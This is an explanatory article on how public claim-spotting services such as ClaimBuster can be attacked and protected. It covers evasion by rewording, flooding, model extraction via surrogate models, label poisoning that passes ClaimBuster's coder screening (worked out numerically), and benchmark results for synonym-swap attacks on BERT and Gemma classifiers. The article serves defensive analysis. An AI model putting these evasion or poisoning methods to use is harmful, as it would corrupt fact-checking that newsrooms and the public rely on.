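# Public claim-spotting APIs as targets: how automated fact-checking tools can be exploited and protected

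## What claim-spotting services do and why someone might game them

Fact-checking means assessing whether claims made in speech or writing are true. Publishers check their own material before they print it, and organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States check politicians' statements after they are made. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a single claim can take a professional several hours or several days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs about a third of a million sentences through its software on a typical weekday, far more than any newsroom could read.

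Newsrooms can use claim-spotting software for a first pass through a stream of text, to pick out the sentences that contain factual claims worth checking. Some developers offer it publicly through an API, which lets other programs send text and receive an answer. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (Meng, Devasier and colleagues, 2020) describes one such service, ClaimBuster at the University of Texas at Arlington, and warns that its public availability may leave it open to exploitation.

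### The four steps of automated fact-checking

Researchers usually split automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict and justification. An example that Guo and colleagues take from PolitiFact shows all four. In a September 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. Claim detection means picking out that statement from the debate. Evidence retrieval means finding the employment figures, which showed a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. The verdict was "false", and the justification was the published explanation of how the figures supported that verdict.

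People did that check, and they still do most of this work. Few research systems attempt the whole sequence. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites a content analysis in which only 31% of the papers that set out to automate fact-checking included a method for retrieving evidence. Full Fact deliberately automates only part of the process. Its AI team explains in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) that it uses models to find, label and score claims and to match them against earlier fact-checks, but never to judge whether a claim is true.

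Claim spotting is the first of the four steps, so if it misses a sentence, nobody looks up evidence for that sentence.

Which claims deserve checking is a matter of judgement. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, by ClaimBuster's developers Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, counts a factual claim as check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true. "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive" meets this definition, while "Next Tuesday is Election day" is factual but not check-worthy. Guo and colleagues point out that such judgements change over time and differ between social groups, and that the wider public may think a falsehood aimed at a minority less worth checking. Other researchers ignore importance and ask only whether evidence could settle the claim. This makes it harder to say that someone has fooled a claim spotter, because the right answer for the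 original sentence was already partly a matter of opinion.

### The score and the ranked list

A claim spotter learns from sentences that people have already labelled. For a new sentence *w*, it then outputs a check-worthiness score, which Meng and colleagues define as

CWS(*w*) = P(*w* is a check-worthy factual claim | *w*),

the model's estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the sentence belongs in the check-worthy class. Their newest model gave 0.9999 to "The U.S. loses millions of lives each year to homicide" and about 0.00006 to "I really think you're overthinking the situation". The homicide sentence is wildly false, but that has no bearing on its score. A true sentence of the same kind could score just as high.

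The score depends on wording. In the older ClaimBuster model that Hassan and colleagues describe, the two most informative features were past-tense verbs and numbers. In their data, 45% of check-worthy sentences contained a numeric value, compared with 6% of non-factual ones. Later models learn their own cues, but they also take only text as input, so they can't account for how many people will hear a claim or what harm it might do.

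Fact-checkers usually see the scores as a ranked list. ClaimBuster's debate page lets readers sort sentences by score and set a minimum, and Full Fact shows its users the most check-worthy claims each morning, grouped by topic. The order matters because there are always more claims on the list than fact-checkers can check in a day. In the 21 primary debates before the 2016 US election, ClaimBuster scored 1,260 of the candidates' sentences above 0.5. CNN published 224 verdicts on the same debates, and PolitiFact published 118.

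So the cutoff in practice is rarely 0.5. A team with time for *k* claims sees a sentence only if fewer than *k* others score higher. If *k* is ten and the tenth-highest score is 0.93, the team reads a claim that scores 0.95 but not one that scores 0.91, even though the model still rates the latter as almost certainly check-worthy. A claim can be missed because its own score fell slightly or because enough other sentences rose above it.

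The list can miss claims even when nobody attacks it. The sentences that CNN's journalists chose to check had an average ClaimBuster score of only 0.433, compared with 0.258 for the rest, so a newsroom that read only the top of the list would have missed some of the claims those journalists chose.

### Six kinds of abuse

Meng and colleagues score claims so that fact-checkers do not miss important ones or spend their "intellectual bandwidth" on unimportant ones. Evasion undermines the first aim and flooding the second.

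Evasion is wording a claim so that the tool misses or misjudges it. For example, a biscuit company might want to keep saying, falsely, that its oat biscuits outsell every rival's. Its press officer could try different phrasings until the tool ranks one lower but customers still understand it the same way. Anyone who expects a fact-check to hurt them has this motive, whether an advertiser, a politician or an organised campaign. Testing phrasings requires being able to query the tool or a good copy of it, and without either the press officer can only guess which ones will work.

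Flooding means sending or publishing material that the tool ranks highly, so that fact-checkers waste their time on it. On the morning of the biscuit announcement, the company's supporters might post several hundred statistics about medieval baking. Flooding benefits people who want to draw attention away from something, as well as people who dislike fact-checkers. They don't need access to the API, only the ability to publish somewhere that the tool monitors, although queries would help them choose their material. Flooding also fits awkwardly into standard security categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's March 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) defines an attack on availability as one that keeps other users from timely and reliable access to the system. During a flood, the system can be running perfectly while the fact-checkers who read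 its output are too busy to check other claims.

In model extraction, someone trains a copy of a model on the answers its API returns. A rival software firm could submit a hundred thousand sentences from cookery blogs, keep the scores, and use them to train a working claim spotter without paying anybody to label data. Someone trying to evade the service could use the copy as a surrogate model, testing changes on it without sending the real service more queries that its operator might notice. Both uses require enough access to the API to send many queries. NIST records that researchers got past Proofpoint's commercial email filter by training a surrogate model and applying what they learned to the real one.

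Data poisoning corrupts the examples or labels from which a model learns, so it requires access to the training data. Members of the public can sometimes get that access. ClaimBuster's entry in Slashdot's software directory, *Best AI Fact-Checking Tools of 2026*, invites readers to create an account and help label sentences, and Full Fact has asked thousands of its supporters to help train a tool for checking statistics. If a group signed up together and marked every sentence about one subject as not worth checking, the next version of the model may ignore that subject entirely. Because the attack has no effect until the model is retrained, it suits someone with a lasting interest in one subject better than someone giving a speech in a few days.

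Screening labellers also makes it harder to skew a dataset deliberately. When Hassan and colleagues built theirs, about one in ten of the sentences each participant saw was a hidden test, with a label agreed by three experts. Only 86 of 374 participants qualified as top-quality labellers, and a sentence's label became final only when at least two of those 86, and a majority of those who had labelled it, agreed. A group trying to skew the labels would therefore need several members to pass the test. This screening is good at catching careless people, but probably less good at catching careful people who are dishonest about a single topic.

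Overloading the service is a cruder attack. A prankster could submit a 900-page cookbook over and over on debate night, making a newsroom's requests wait in the queue. This takes only an API key, and it could benefit anyone who wants fact-checkers to be without their tool that evening. ClaimBuster's API key is free, and in 2020 each of its deep-learning models ran on a single graphics card. NIST also describes energy-latency attacks, which use inputs designed to make the model do an unusual amount of computation. These attacks also require only the ability to send queries.

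The last abuse is spying on the service's users. Suppose a newsroom submits sixty old statements by a local official. Anyone who can read the query log then knows that reporters are looking into the official, perhaps weeks before they ask for comment. The official would gain most from this information, which would give them time to prepare a cover story or remove evidence. Ordinary API customers can't see each other's queries, so this abuse requires an employee, an intruder or the owner of the service. NIST's privacy category for predictive models centres on leaks about the model and its training data, so protecting a newsroom's queries is mostly a matter for conventional computer security.

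### What the attacker can see

Evasion and extraction both depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. In what NIST calls the white-box case, the attacker has the model's parameters and training data and can calculate which changes to a sentence will change its score the most. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Many real cases fall between the two. ClaimBuster's developers, for example, published their code and dataset along with the API, so an attacker starts out knowing a fair amount about how the model works.

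With black-box access, some services return a score and others return only a decision, which is called label-only access. Suppose a sentence scores 0.97 and the service counts anything above 0.5 as check-worthy. One rewording brings the score to 0.96 and another to 0.81. An attacker who sees the scores knows to build on the second, but one who sees only labels gets "yes" both times and learns nothing about which changes lower the score until some version falls below the threshold. If the service reports enough decimal places, even very small changes in the score are informative.

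Withholding the score makes attacks slower but still possible. NIST says that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, though this figure is not specific to text. For text, *LBA* (2026) presents a label-only attack whose results kept improving as the attacker was allowed more queries. Those tests used short and long reviews, not political claims. Returning only a yes or no also prevents fact-checkers from ranking claims, which is their reason for using the service.

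Real attackers may use simpler methods. NIST reports a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation at all. Defenders can use access levels to judge what a patient, skilled attacker could do, but not what attackers usually do.

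### A missed claim and a wrong verdict

When a claim spotter misses a claim, the claim goes unchecked, as most claims already do, unless a colleague, a reader or another organisation catches it. How much this matters depends on how heavily the newsroom relies on the tool. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* reports a survey of Arab fact-checking organisations that had adopted Full Fact's software, in which five said it had become their primary means of monitoring media and identifying claims. These organisations may have no other way to catch what the software misses. Misses are also hard to notice because they leave no published mistake for anyone to complain about.

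When a fact-checking system publishes a wrong verdict, it endorses a falsehood or discredits a true statement. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that warning labels make even people who deeply distrust fact-checkers less inclined to believe false claims and less willing to share them. Guo and colleagues consider flat true-or-false verdicts dangerous because many systems never assess their evidence, and prefer to label claims "supported" or "refuted" by the evidence at hand.

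A service that only spots claims can cause the first harm directly but can hardly cause the second, which is where research has concentrated. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 38 attacks that work through the claim and 13 through the evidence, and it sorts them by whether they compromise evidence retrieval or the verdict. It does not include claim detection among the targets. Much of what we can say about how robust claim spotters are therefore has to come from research on similar text classifiers.

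### The tools in use in 2026

ClaimBuster still offers free API keys. Full Fact sells licences for its tools, which more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use. A November 2025 newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network reported that Full Fact was offering the tools to American newsrooms ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Full Fact fine-tuned BERT, a comparatively small language model from Google, to sort claims by type and discard those nobody can verify, such as predictions. It has since added generative models to match repeated claims and to find health claims in long videos. The Spanish organisation Maldita also uses large language models to identify and categorise claims, according to iMEdD Lab's *AI and the Future of News*, and Aos Fatos in Brazil is developing a tool for checking live coverage.

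The small models still perform well. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 123,722 samples in 16 languages, and models fine-tuned for the task consistently beat general language models given instructions but no examples. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) describes the same pattern in the CheckThat! competitions, but also cites a 2024 experiment in which prompts built from annotation guidelines matched fine-tuned models on most datasets. Work on small language models continues, for instance in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026).

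The same security questions apply when a newsroom prompts a commercial language model, but some of the answers differ. The newsroom keeps its prompt private, but anyone can buy access to the same underlying model and practise attacks on it. The risk of poisoning depends on the provider's training data, and the provider also holds the query log. Larger models can still be attacked. The label-only attack in *LBA* also worked on three large language models, and *Fact2Fiction* (2025) used planted evidence against fact-checking systems built from language-model agents.

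## Records of a deployed system: ClaimBuster's public service

ClaimBuster's developers published papers, code and data as they built the service, so outsiders can work out fairly precisely what an attacker could reach. Meng and colleagues noted in 2020 that Full Fact had released few details of its comparable system.

### From debate nights to a daily e-mail

The team began building ClaimBuster in December 2014 and published its first results in 2015. It then ran the system during the 2016 US presidential campaign, covering 21 primary debates and four general-election debates. A decoding device extracted the closed captions from the television broadcast, and the model scored each sentence as the candidates spoke. The highest-scoring sentences went straight onto the project's website and Twitter account.

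Hassan and colleagues also set ClaimBuster to monitor 2,220 Twitter accounts belonging to American politicians and news organisations. The model had been trained only on debates, and it did much worse on tweets. In a sample of 1,000 political tweets, human readers found 39 that were worth checking. The model's top ten included only five of these, and its top hundred only 19, whereas about 94% of its top hundred debate sentences were check-worthy. Much of the Twitter list was therefore unimportant even without an attack. Flooding it would have taken less effort than flooding a debate transcript, although attackers would have needed one of the 2,220 accounts to get their tweets into the system.

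ClaimBuster's own Twitter account retweeted the claims that the system scored as check-worthy. The score doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so the account could spread a false statistic as readily as a true one. A high score might therefore have helped a politician spread a misleading number.

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, used the API's scores to compile a daily e-mail for fact-checkers. Li (2021), the project's leader, listed the Washington Post, the New York Times and PolitiFact among the recipients in *Research on Computational Fact-Checking and Knowledge Graphs*. The e-mail recommended claims from CNN programmes, tweets, Facebook posts and the Congressional Record. According to Meng and colleagues, the collaboration had helped to determine which claims major news outlets checked. By 2020, changing a ClaimBuster score could therefore have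 had some effect on which claims professional fact-checkers read.

By that year the team's own projects had called the API more than 47 million times, and Duke had called it more than 456,000 times. The heaviest internal user was ClaimPortal, the team's site for searching and scoring tweets. Duke made less than 1% of these calls, but its e-mail was what reached newsrooms, so the number of calls is a poor measure of influence.

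These totals also suggest how easily an attacker could hide. NIST's figure of 1,000 queries to evade a classifier would have added about 0.002% to the traffic. A hundred thousand queries, perhaps enough to train a copy of the model, would have added about 0.2%. The operator would have to count calls by key to notice either, and one person might register for several keys. Meng and colleagues give no count for members of the public, who are the most likely attackers.

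### The service since 2020

The API remained available after the publication of the paper that first described its risks. In the journal version, published in August 2024, Meng and colleagues added an analysis of the deployment's impact and again released a public API, along with the code, the dataset, the labelling platform and notebooks for running the software. In December 2025, ClaimBuster's *Automated Live Fact-Checking* page still offered users the option to find claims in a text or check a single claim. The single-claim check draws on Google's collection of published fact-checks, on knowledge bases and on ordinary search results. The terms seem to have changed little since 2020, when a free key was the only requirement for using the API, and the keys are still free.

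There has been less activity in the public training code. RepositoryStats' *utaresearch / claimbuster-spotter*, a third-party listing, shows that the team created the repository in May 2019 and had made 170 sets of changes, the latest in about 2023 or 2024. The deployed model may still have changed since then, because the team could retrain it on new data without editing the code. If it hasn't changed, a rewording that evaded it two years ago will still evade it today, but data poisoning would be less of a concern.

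Maintenance is a constraint on projects of this kind. Duke's Reporters' Lab stopped updating FactStream, an app that collected the work of three American fact-checking organisations, at the end of 2024. More than 56,000 people had downloaded it, but Ryan (2024) explained in *Reporters' Lab discontinues FactStream app* that the lab lacked the resources to keep it going. A university team in the same position may be unable to sustain a safeguard that requires somebody to watch API traffic every day.

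### The 2020 warning

At the end of their 2020 paper, Meng and colleagues wrote that ClaimBuster, as a public API, "may be susceptible to exploitation without incorporating mechanisms that improve its robustness". As an example, they cited experiments in which Di Jin and colleagues had strongly influenced a model's classifications by replacing certain words with synonyms.

ClaimBuster's older model shows why a synonym can matter. Hassan and colleagues gave it a separate input for each of 6,549 word stems that appeared in the labelled debates. If "bankrupt" appeared in those debates and "insolvent" did not, the model would have learned something about "bankrupt" but would have had no input for "insolvent", even though most readers would take them to mean the same thing. The newer model should handle synonyms better because it is built on BERT, which has already learned from billions of words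 of other text. But BERT was one of the models that Jin and colleagues had attacked.

Meng and colleagues described no attack on ClaimBuster and did not test it against synonym swaps. They had used adversarial training, but to stop a large model from overfitting a small dataset. They listed defence against malicious users as future work and said they were already researching it. Their warning was an informed guess based on their close knowledge of the system and evidence from other classifiers.

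### What outsiders could see

The guess was reasonable given how much the team had made public.

| Public item | What an honest user can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Check-worthiness scores | Rank a long transcript and read the top first | Compare wordings to see which one scores lower |
| Training code and settings | Reproduce the results or run a private copy | Build a close surrogate model |
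| 9,674 labelled debate sentences | Train and compare other claim spotters | Train the surrogate and look for subjects with few examples |
| Labelling site | Help to improve the dataset | Submit false labels |
| Rules for paying and selecting labellers | Judge how far to trust the labels | Work out how many wrong answers the rules allow |

With both the code and the data, an attacker could train a version of ClaimBuster and practise on it without querying the real service, so limits on API queries would not prevent this. The developers ran each of their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, and their paper lists the main settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The copy would not match the deployed model exactly, because training involves some randomness and the team may have since changed its data, but it would probably be close enough to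 be useful.

Keeping everything secret would also have had drawbacks. Meng and colleagues compared their model with the two best systems from a 2019 claim-spotting competition, but had to leave several measurements blank because neither team had released its code. (The winning team had trained its own model on labels from ClaimBuster's API.) Outsiders looking for weaknesses in a closed system face the same difficulty, so a flaw that independent researchers could have found and reported may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

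The team could not take back the code now. The repository, *claimbuster spotter*, contains training code for three types of model, including the adversarially trained one, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. RepositoryStats counted 20 forks, which are copies made by other users. But the team can still control the next model. If it trained that model partly on recent sentences that it did not publish, copies built from the old data would gradually become less accurate at predicting how the live service behaves.

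The service could also change what its API returns. Some fact-checking researchers dislike check-worthiness scores for reasons unrelated to security. Lev Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, whose 2018 model only sorts sentences into checkable and non-checkable, argued that professional fact-checkers should decide how important a claim is. A service that returned only those two labels would leave that decision to fact-checkers and also give attackers less information.

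### How ClaimBuster screened its labellers

The labelling site gave outsiders a possible way into the training data. In the early years the team recruited paid participants, mostly students, professors and journalists, through flyers, social media and e-mail. Everyone practised on 30 sentences, with the answers explained, before starting, and some attended workshops. The team had also tried CrowdFlower, a platform for hiring online workers, but was unimpressed with the labels from a small pilot.

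By 2020 the site had 581 users, but Meng and colleagues counted only 69 of them, about 12%, as high-quality coders. To qualify, a coder had to label at least 100 sentences and reach a pay rate of 5 cents per sentence. The rate depended mainly on hidden test sentences, which the team called screening sentences.

Each correct answer on a screening sentence counted as −0.2 and each wrong answer as 2.5. The coder's quality score, LQ, was the average of these, so a lower score was better. For a coder who got a share *e* of the screening sentences wrong,

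LQ = −0.2(1 − *e*) + 2.5*e* = −0.2 + 2.7*e*.

The pay rate in cents was then

R = (coder's average sentence length ÷ overall average length)^1.5 × (3 − 7 × LQ ÷ 0.2) × 0.6^(sentences skipped ÷ sentences answered).

If the coder's sentences were of average length and the coder skipped none, the first and last factors both equal 1. The formula then simplifies to

R = 3 − 35(−0.2 + 2.7*e*) = 10 − 94.5*e*.

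A coder with no errors earned 10 cents per sentence. To earn at least 5 cents, a coder needed an *e* of at most 5 ÷ 94.5, or about 5.3%. Hassan and colleagues had used a cutoff in 2017 of a quality score of zero or lower, which would have allowed an *e* of up to 7.4% under the same weights.

In practice the 2020 rule was even stricter for newcomers. If about one sentence in ten was still a test, someone who had labelled 100 sentences would have met about ten tests, and a single mistake would have cut their pay to about half a cent. A coder needed at least 19 tests before one mistake was tolerable. Someone guessing at random would have got half the tests wrong, and at that error rate the formula gives a pay rate of minus 37 cents a sentence.

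Skipping also reduced pay. A coder who skipped one sentence for every one answered lost 40% of the pay rate. One who skipped about 1.4 for every answer could not reach 5 cents even with a perfect record, assuming sentences of average length. This penalty is a useful obstacle to poisoning because the site handed out sentences at random. Someone who cared only about immigration couldn't skip ahead to those sentences and would have had to label hundreds of others accurately first.

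In the 2017 data, the 86 top-quality participants supplied 52,333 of the 76,552 labels, or 68%, so the screening excluded almost a third. These figures don't show whether any of the 86 were dishonest.

### Lying about one subject

A coder could deliberately mislabel sentences about immigration and still pass this screening. Immigration accounted for about 10% of the sentences that ClaimBuster scored highly in the 2016 primary debates, and 238 of the 1,032 screening sentences, or 23%, were check-worthy. If a coder's tests had roughly this mix, someone who marked every check-worthy immigration sentence as not worth checking, and labeled everything else correctly, would fail only about 2.3% of them. That coder would earn about 7.8 cents a sentence and count as high-quality.

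The same trick would not work for the economy, which made up about half of the high-scoring sentences. A coder who lied about all of those economic sentences would fail about 11.5% of the tests and earn nothing. The screening therefore protects large subjects much better than small ones.

The team could look at each coder's mistakes by subject, but it would need a lot of data. If one sentence in ten were a test, a coder would see a check-worthy immigration test only about once every 430 sentences. The top-quality participants in 2017 had supplied about 600 labels each on average, so a typical one would have seen one or two such tests. That is too few to tell a liar from an honest coder who misread a sentence. Adding tests on subjects that somebody might want to manipulate would help.

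As a second safeguard, a sentence in the dataset received a final label only if at least two high-quality coders had given it that label and none had disagreed. The 2017 rule had required only a majority. Requiring unanimity makes it harder to insert a false label, because one honest coder can prevent it, but it also lets one dishonest coder keep a correct label out.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that dishonest coders supply a share *q* of the high-quality labels on their chosen subject and always lie about it, while honest coders are always right. Consider the first two high-quality labels that a sentence receives:

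- Both are dishonest with probability *q*², and a false label enters the dataset.
- One is honest and one dishonest with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the sentence gets no final label.
- Both are honest with probability (1 − *q*)², and the correct label enters.

If *q* is 10%, the group falsifies about 1% of the sentences on its subject and blocks about 18%. The group would be about seven of ClaimBuster's 69 paid coders if they all did equal amounts of work.

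Blocking sentences from the dataset is harder to notice than falsifying their labels, because a reviewer reading the finished dataset might spot an obviously wrong label on a sentence about border crossings but wouldn't see the sentences that were left out. To detect blocking, the developers would need to examine the disputed sentences. Disagreements concentrated on one subject and a few accounts would suggest deliberate blocking, since ordinary disagreements should be scattered across subjects and people. The harm from the missing sentences is less certain, because a model built on BERT might still recognise claims about immigration from their resemblance to claims about other things, particularly if they contain numbers.

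Publishing the data may also have weakened the tests. In 2017, Hassan and colleagues compared training sets of different sizes, all of which contained the 1,032 screening sentences. The labelling site stopped showing ordinary sentences once they had a final label, so if the public dataset also includes the screening sentences, a coder who recognised a sentence from it could guess that it was a test. Replacing the tests after each release would be an easy way to solve this problem.

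Bad labels could also spread beyond ClaimBuster. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) proposes the team's data as a resource for building other claim detectors and notes that several fact-checking organisations already use such models. Correcting ClaimBuster's training set would not fix models that others had already trained on an older download. With dated releases and a list of corrected labels, those users would at least know when to retrain.

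### Access at Full Fact and Google

Full Fact is more selective about who may use its tools. Anyone who wants to license or test the software must contact Full Fact. On an undated request form, it asks what type of organisation the applicant represents, how many people would use the tools and why they want access. It also asks fact-checkers whether they are verified signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network. The biscuit company's press officer would have to lie on the form or explain why they want the software.

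This gives Full Fact a named customer whom it can question or cut off. It offers less protection against a dishonest employee at a licensed newsroom or someone who has stolen an employee's password. It also puts off legitimate users whom ClaimBuster's free key serves well, such as a student testing a claim spotter for political bias or a local reporter without a budget.

Google's *Fact Check Tools API* separates reading from writing, and its documentation says that any developer with an API key can search the fact-checks that also appear in the public Fact Check Explorer. The search returns articles that fact-checkers have already published and doesn't score new sentences, so an attacker can't use it to get check-worthiness scores.

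Writing through Google's API requires more permission. Publishers use it to add or edit ClaimReview, markup that tells search engines which claim an article checks and what the verdict was. They need authorisation through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. Any account with full or restricted access to a site can create markup for any article on that site. A dishonest website owner could still get permission to mark up their own articles, but not to change PolitiFact's verdicts.

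ClaimBuster could adopt a similar division without closing its API. Anyone with a free key could still get scores, but people whose labels go into the training data would have to show who they are, for instance through a university or newsroom account. These checks would make it harder for one person to pose as two agreeing coders, which the quality tests can't detect. They would do little against a group of real people with a shared political aim, so the team would still need to look for suspicious patterns in the labels.

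### Looking for signs of an attack

The published records show that ClaimBuster was exposed to several kinds of attack, but they can't show whether anyone carried one out. To find out, an investigator would need the history of each API key and labelling account. Someone trying to evade the model through the API might send dozens of slightly different versions of one sentence, but so might a researcher testing the model's robustness or a speechwriter trying to settle on a phrase. To tell these cases apart, the investigator would have to find out which version the person eventually published and whether it was misleading.

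Keeping such detailed logs is risky because they also record what newsrooms are looking into. The team could reduce that risk by deleting the text of queries after a short period and keeping only the counts for longer, although a slow attack would then be harder to reconstruct. Even a complete log would miss an attacker who had trained a private copy from the public code and data, because that person could do all the testing on the copy before publishing the final wording.

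## Laboratory attacks: small wording changes that alter a classifier's answer

Anyone who wants to evade ClaimBuster, whether through a free key or on a private copy, has to find a wording that fools it. Researchers have studied how to find such wordings for years on other text classifiers, mostly ones that sort reviews into positive and negative or flag unreliable news. They call the attacked model the victim. A successful rewording is called an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, while keeping its meaning, so that the model answers wrongly.

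### How a score guides the search

Suppose the biscuit company's press officer has a 20-word sentence and five possible substitutes for each word. That allows 6^20 versions, or nearly four quadrillion, which is too many to try. If the classifier returns a score, the press officer can remove each word in turn to measure how much it affects the score, which takes about 20 queries. They can then try substitutes for only the most influential words, keeping whichever version scores lowest. Changing four words this way takes another 20 queries, for a total of about 40.

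The search also needs a limit on meaning, or the easiest way to lower the score would be to write about something else. Researchers usually count an attack on a text *x* as successful if it produces a text *x\** for which

f(*x\**) ≠ f(*x*) and sim(*x*, *x\**) ≥ ε,

where f is the classifier's answer, sim is an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity that the researchers will accept.

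Small changes are easier to hide in images than in text. An image file stores colours as numbers, and an attacker can shift thousands of them by amounts too small to see. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, note that text has no equivalent of this invisible noise. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and changing even one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The difficulty remains even with white-box access, because the ideal change that it lets an attacker calculate may not correspond to any actual word.

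### TextFooler, the attack behind the warning

The synonym attack that Meng and colleagues cited in their 2020 warning is called TextFooler. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used it against BERT and two older kinds of model. TextFooler follows roughly the search described above and accepts only replacements that pass automatic checks on grammar and meaning. The researchers ran it on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, with these results for BERT:

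| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence each | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 166 |
| News items, sorted by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 827 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 |
| News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 4,403 |

The one-sentence reviews are the closest to what a claim spotter reads. TextFooler changed about three words in twenty there.

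Most of the drop in accuracy depended on using the classifier's score to choose which words to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

TextFooler overturned about 80% of the fake-news classifier's correct answers, compared with 85% to 93% on the other datasets. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real, which is the error someone spreading false news would want. If half the test articles were fake, and all the articles that kept their correct label were fakes, then about two-fifths of the fakes would have kept theirs. Length alone probably doesn't explain the attack's lower success rate on news articles, because the long film reviews were hardly safer than the single sentences.

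Human judges mostly agreed that the altered film reviews kept their meaning. They gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time, and rated the grammar of the altered versions 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. Agreement fell to 85% on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "kid" to "girl" doesn't affect whether a review is favourable, but evidence that a kid is running doesn't show that a girl is running. Factual claims have the same problem, since fact-checkers check such details.

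Adversarial examples made for one model often failed to fool another. Jin and colleagues tested long film reviews that had fooled one of their three models on the other two, which still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. However, those models had quite different designs. A copy of ClaimBuster trained from its public code would match the original much more closely.

### BODEGA: the same attacks on misinformation detectors

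Reviews are a poor guide to how well misinformation detectors hold up, and earlier studies of such detectors had nearly all used different data, models and attacks. Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark called BODEGA so that researchers could compare them. It has four tasks:

- **Partisan news:** does an article's writing style suggest a strongly partisan outlet?
- **Propaganda:** does a sentence use a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving?
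- **Fact-checking:** do the accompanying passages from Wikipedia support a claim or refute it?
- **Rumours:** does a Twitter thread begin with a rumour?

The researchers set aside about 400 texts per task for attack and trained four victim models. The smallest was a BiLSTM, an older type of network with about a million parameters. The others were BERT and two versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They ran eight attack methods, including TextFooler, against every model on every task, in both untargeted and targeted versions, for a total of 256 experiments. In the untargeted version, any change in the model's answer counted as a success. The targeted version required the attacker to alter a text the model had correctly flagged so that the model no longer flagged it.

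Attackers in BODEGA can see the target classifier's score, know its general design, have its training data and can send unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues concede that social media platforms reveal almost none of this. ClaimBuster's developers, however, have made all of it public. BODEGA's assumptions therefore fit a public claim spotter better than they fit the platforms its makers had in mind.

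### How BODEGA scores an attack

Instead of fixing a minimum similarity in advance, BODEGA builds similarity into the result. Each attempt receives

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the victim's answer changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how closely two sentences agree in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Character similarity is

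1 − (number of single-character edits between the two texts ÷ length of the longer text).

The benchmark then averages the scores over all the texts, so failed attacks pull the average down.

In one published example, a sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and said that the Trump administration was obviously firm with Russia. The BiLSTM correctly labelled it propaganda. BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, tried 26 versions and changed "Despite" to "Given". This lowered the model's estimated probability of propaganda from 94.8% to 45.4%, which changed the label to "no propaganda".

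Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits, ignoring capitals, and the sentence is 131 characters long, so the character similarity between the two versions is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. If the two versions had a BLEURT score of 0.9, the attack's BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

The change slightly alters the meaning, because "despite" and "given" relate the two halves of the sentence differently. But the insult to the left and the praise for the administration remain, so the propagandist has lost very little. The example also makes the attack look stronger than it was, because the BiLSTM was the weakest of the four classifiers attacked and was barely more than 50% confident in its new answer. For a claim spotter, though, a drop in score from 0.95 to 0.45 would mean that most fact-checkers never read the sentence.

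### Larger models were not safer

BERT-ATTACK scored best on three of the four tasks. In the untargeted tests, averaged across the classifiers attacked, it changed 90% of the answers on partisan news, using 910 queries per article, and 83% on fact-checking, using 153. On propaganda, where the texts are single sentences, it changed 72% with only 76 queries. Another method changed 84% of the propaganda answers but needed 887 queries. Rumour detection was the hardest task to attack. BERT-ATTACK changed 62% of those answers, often with a large loss of meaning.

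The size of the victim mattered less than one might expect. This table gives the best attack's average BODEGA score in the targeted tests, so lower numbers mean a more robust model:

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

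Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes from the fact-checking task, where attacks scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. On propaganda, attacks were 6% more successful against Gemma 7B, but on partisan news they were much less successful against it than against BERT. The smallest model was the most vulnerable on every task.

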